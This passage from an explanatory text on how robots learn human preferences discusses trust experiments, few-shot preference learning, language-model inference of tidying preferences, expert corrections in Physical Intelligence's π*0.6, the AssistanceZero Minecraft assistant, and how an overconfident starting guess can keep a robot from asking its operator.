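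The most trusted program in the table learned nothing from the person it was advising. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that data about other people can replace much of the elicitation when people want similar things. All the participants were students at the same university, and most cared more about health than time. The researchers expect a shared estimate to be less accurate for a more varied population.

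Team performance didn't differ significantly between the three versions in either experiment. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which discusses the 24 students from the second experiment, suggests that they usually had enough information to decide for themselves. They acted much the same whatever the program recommended, and the version that adopted their weights agreed with them more often. If so, the extra trust came largely from advice that matched what they already intended to do. Such advice might still reduce their workload, but the extra trust isn't evidence of better decisions. Testing whether the program improves decisions would require it to know something important that the person doesn't, as the scouts do when they find a suspicious device.

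Bhat and colleagues also simulated the search with different levels of danger. When about 30 per cent of the sites had a threat, the simulated people still trusted a program fairly highly even if its priorities differed from theirs. At 70 per cent, a cautious simulated person soon lost trust in a program that took risks. This could help explain why trust didn't vary in the scout game, where little could go badly wrong. However, the simulated people's trust followed the same kind of model that the program used to predict it, so the results show what the model implies more than how people behave.

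In one of the simulations, trust stayed low even though the person and the program had the same values. Both were extremely cautious, so the program kept recommending the armoured robot. But the simulated person judged each recommendation by what happened at that site, and at most of the safer sites the armoured robot wasn't needed. The inspection robot could have the same problem if it avoids a cracked ceiling, as its operator would want, and the ceiling then stays up.

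## Combining pretrained models with a few human answers

Yuan and colleagues gave their scouts some knowledge at the start, but outside a game, a robot usually needs training to get that kind of knowledge. In the same paper as their virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues reviewed how developers train robots with human feedback and concluded that this feedback alone can't produce the behaviour developers want. Developers often let the robot practise in simulation first, or train it on synthetic feedback, which a program generates. They then use feedback from real people to adjust a robot that already works to some extent.

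The evidence for this is fairly thin. The review covers 20 studies out of 199 records from a single database, and cites eight of them for this point. It doesn't compare robots that had earlier training with robots that didn't. Coroiu and colleagues also left out any study that didn't measure both how people affected the robot and how the robot affected people. Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger ones weren't the sort of people who would use the robots.

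The conclusion is still plausible, because someone who can only press thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have to watch an untrained arm miss a cup many times before it picked one up by chance. Coroiu and colleagues add that earlier training shapes the feedback, since it determines the behaviour people react to.

### Preferences from earlier tasks

Christiano and colleagues' network had to learn from scratch which aspects of each task mattered. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) first trained a similar network on comparisons from ten other tasks. These came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening doors and closing windows. A program labelled the comparisons using each task's true reward function, so this stage involved no people.

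The training looks for good starting parameters, from which the network can adapt to a new task in a few steps like this one:

adapted parameters = starting parameters − α × (slope of the prediction error on the new task's comparisons)

As before, α sets the step size. The best starting parameters are those that give the lowest error *after* adapting, averaged over the ten earlier tasks. When a new task begins, a person compares pairs of short clips, the network adapts to the answers, and the robot practises with the resulting reward function. Each time the person gives more answers, the program returns to the starting parameters and adapts again using all the answers so far.

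On six new tasks with simulated answers, this method matched an earlier one, PEBBLE, while using a twentieth as many comparisons. With that few, the robot solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful. But PEBBLE had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250, which would take a person about 83 minutes without a break at four seconds each.

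Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with real people on four simpler tasks. The program picked the pairs of clips on which its predictions disagreed most, but these often looked identical to people, so the researchers let people skip questions and added more random pairs. In the two Meta-World tasks, people found the questions easier when the network was pretrained, probably because the robot moved towards the objects and its attempts were easier to tell apart.

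A real arm then had to reach a position that the program could learn only from comparisons, which were again simulated. The arm ended up about 6 centimetres from that position on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE.

The knowledge that carries over here is mostly about tasks. Every comparison in the earlier training had a right answer, so the network could learn that handles matter, but not that one owner wants the drawer closed quietly. To learn how preferences differ between people, it would need data from many of them, like the data behind Newman's household program.

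### Language models as a first guess

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. TidyBot, a 2023 system that Li and colleagues cite, uses a language model to summarise a person's preferences for tidying a room. Li and colleagues' own household robot also learns while people use it.

The robot's language model receives a task, a description of the objects and a written record of earlier feedback. The record includes direct instructions and changes people make themselves, such as moving a cup the robot has just put down. It also includes physical failures, such as trying to put something into a closed container. The model writes down the preferences it infers and plans which objects should go on, in or near which others. A second program then works out exact positions. When the notes become too long for the model to process at once, it condenses them into more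 general ones. The model's parameters don't change.

Li and colleagues tested this on tidying a table, with and without the parts of the prompt that deal with learning preferences:

| Objects | Measure | With preference learning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | Match with the true preference | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Boxes and cylinders | Following it in new scenes | 85 | 67 |
| Everyday items | Match with the true preference | 0.86 | 0.39 |
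| Everyday items | Following it in new scenes | 93 | 89 |

(The match compares the meaning of two written preferences and is 1 if they are the same. The other score appears to be out of 100.)

The model arranged everyday items on the table almost as well when it hadn't learned the preference properly as when it had, perhaps because it could already predict fairly well how people like to arrange them. Li and colleagues noticed that the model already captured many common preferences, so they chose more distinctive ones for their later tests in simulated rooms. This made it easier to tell whether the robot had learned a preference or guessed it.

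The preferences were also simple ones that Li and colleagues wrote themselves. A typical one was to lay everything flat instead of stacking it. The study therefore doesn't test whether the robot could work out what a real household wants, where people may disagree or not know what they prefer until they see it.

Knowing what people like doesn't give a robot the skill to do it, either. When a language model also had to choose exact positions for three to five objects on a dining table, it placed them all without collisions 57 per cent of the time. A conventional optimisation program managed it every time. (The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old by now, so current models would probably do better.)

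For the inspection robot, a language model might be most useful before the first question. It could suggest that operators often care about cracked ceilings and about getting the robot back, and engineers could then add those features.

### Correcting a robot that already works

People can also correct a trained robot while it works. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of DAgger, the method from the racing game. An expert watches the robot and takes over by remote control only when it seems necessary.

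Physical Intelligence's robot starts with a model trained first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the task. The robot attempts the task repeatedly. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert watches some attempts and steps in to correct mistakes. As the company points out, a robot that just copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. So the method needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones.

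For this, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Each step costs 1 and failure costs a large amount, so a situation 100 steps from success has a value of −100. The program then calculates

advantage of an action = reward over the next few steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

If the network predicts 100 remaining steps and ten steps later predicts 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100, or 10, which means the robot made more progress than expected. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, labeled "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "positive" label, so it tends to produce the better kind of action. Human corrections are automatically labeled positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well.

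On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Amin and colleagues don't think corrections alone could have achieved this. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts don't correct consistently, and it is hard to improve qualities like overall speed by stepping in. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't have tried, so the robot has to make the remaining improvements through its own practice.

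This human feedback is much more about skill than values. The reward function counts steps and failures the same way for every user. A person's taste can enter through the definition of success. In one test, for example, a folded shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. But someone happy to wait twice as long for neater folding would need a different reward function.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) lets people express such a preference more directly, by asking for a particular speed or quality in the prompt. This successor can follow such requests because it was trained on attempts of varying quality, each labeled for how fast and how good it was. An operator's *w* could in principle determine what to request without retraining, but someone would still have to find out *w*. The single model also matched the separately trained models on laundry, espresso and boxes.

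A pretrained robot model can also learn from spoken coaching. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot got partway through after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coaching sessions, Physical Intelligence trained another part of the system to produce the steps itself, and the robot's performance without a coach improved significantly. Nobody had to operate the arms by remote control, but the model's training data already included at least two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as a lot of material from the web.

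Other recent work changes when and how the robot uses corrections. *π∗0.6* alternates between collecting data and training, whereas *Training in Deployment* (2026) updates the whole model while the robot is working. *BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that people correct some aspects of a movement more consistently than others. Its policy stays close to the corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. This resembles how Merker and colleagues detected which features a teacher was paying attention to.

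These methods still require human and robot time. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that corrections on physical robots are costly and hard to collect from many users in many places at once. Collecting corrections during paid work is one way to reduce the cost. Physical Intelligence describes robots that pack orders in customers' warehouses, where people step in when the model fails and the resulting data help improve the next version. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the *π∗0.6* recipe to a humanoid robot for shops.

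It may also be possible to teach a robot a new skill without retraining anything. In *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra uses a few demonstrations to write a reusable strategy for each part of the task. The robot works out its movements from what it sees at the time, checks the result and records failures and repairs. It succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, and in 92.4 per cent on a version with altered conditions. The agent could also complete tasks without demonstrations, but not reliably enough for Nie and colleagues to keep the resulting skills. A few demonstrations were enough here only because they built on a very large amount of pretraining.

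### An assistant with 10^400 possible goals

Most of the assistance games described earlier had only a few possible goals, such as three or four recipes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the blueprint. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

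Telling 10^400 equally likely goals apart would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. The assistant can help without asking any questions because houses follow patterns that make some goals more likely than others, and because it can infer a lot from what the person builds. If the person lays out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the rest before it knows anything about the roof.

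The assistant learned what houses tend to look like from simulated games that used houses people had built for an earlier dataset. At each step, one part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses both predictions to look several moves ahead. With a simulated partner, the assistant built 27 per cent of each new house and reduced the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. A standard learning method that had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time built at most 7 per cent.

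Training this way takes far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a realistic simulated person. They recorded just 18 games by five people, half of them with a human assistant, and compared several kinds of model. The percentages below show how much of a house each had built after five minutes on its own:

| Builder | House completed |
|---|---|
| Real people | 42% |
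| Model that maximises reward, with some randomness | 96% |
| Model that copies the recorded games | 17% |
| Model that copies the games and plans ahead | 44% |

The model in the second row, which is close to the Boltzmann-rational model, predicted people's actions poorly, and models that only maximised reward produced the worst assistants. The formula could still work when an operator chooses between two routes. But building a house takes hundreds of decisions, and a model that is slightly too capable at each one ends up acting nothing like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the model in the last row.

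Sixteen people then each built the same house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained one's at 1.7. People also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after a person had removed one or two.

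Both computer assistants used the same 18 recorded games and the same collection of houses, so the training method made a large difference. But neither could have worked with the 18 games alone. The assistant learned how people build from the human data and got nearly all of its practice in simulation.

### When the starting guess is wrong

A person with unusual priorities might have trouble correcting a robot that starts out confident about what people want. Suppose 99 out of 100 earlier operators valued time, so the inspection robot starts out 99 per cent sure that the new operator does too (*w* = 0.8), but this one values samples (*w* = 0.2). As before, each refusal of the ten-minute proposal divides the odds that the operator values time by 3.3. Four refusals in a row bring the probability below one half, and seven make the robot 98 per cent sure that the operator values samples. Real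 operators sometimes give the wrong answer, so reaching even odds would take about seven answers on average.

That isn't many answers, and a more confident starting guess requires only a few more. If only one operator in 1,000 valued samples, two more refusals in a row would be enough. But no number of answers can correct a starting guess that gives a possibility zero probability, as happens when the robot lacks a feature for it.

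A more serious problem is that the robot may never ask. If the starting probability is 0.99, a refusal of the thirty-minute proposal would lower it only to 0.73, which still favours the short route. A robot that looks one question ahead will therefore calculate that the question has no value and set off without asking. This is the best policy on average, but the one operator in a hundred who prefers otherwise gets a route worth 1.2 instead of 3.2. Language models that write their own questions may make this problem worse if, like two that Pathak and Krishna tested, they mostly ask people to confirm a favoured guess.

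Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide to how they behave. Hejna and Sadigh saw pretraining get in the way when a robot had to close a door. The quickest solution was to slam the arm into the door, but the pretrained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. They expect that training a reward function from scratch would work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

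Other results are more encouraging. Newman's household program adapted quickly even though its starting weights came from other users. In the Minecraft study, one or two corrections were sometimes enough, but the houses people built came from the same collection as the training houses. Someone who wanted to build a bridge might have needed many more corrections. None of these experiments compared people with common preferences to people with rare ones, so estimates of how many answers an unusual person needs still come mostly from calculation.

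Engineers could make the robot less confident at the start by limiting the probability to 0.9. The thirty-minute question would then be worth 0.17, enough to justify a wait of about two minutes. But 99 operators would have to answer a question mainly for the benefit of one. It would take less of their time if the robot stated its assumption, "I'm treating time as more important than samples", and let the operator object. Most operators could ignore the message, and the one who disagreed could correct the robot before it chose a route.
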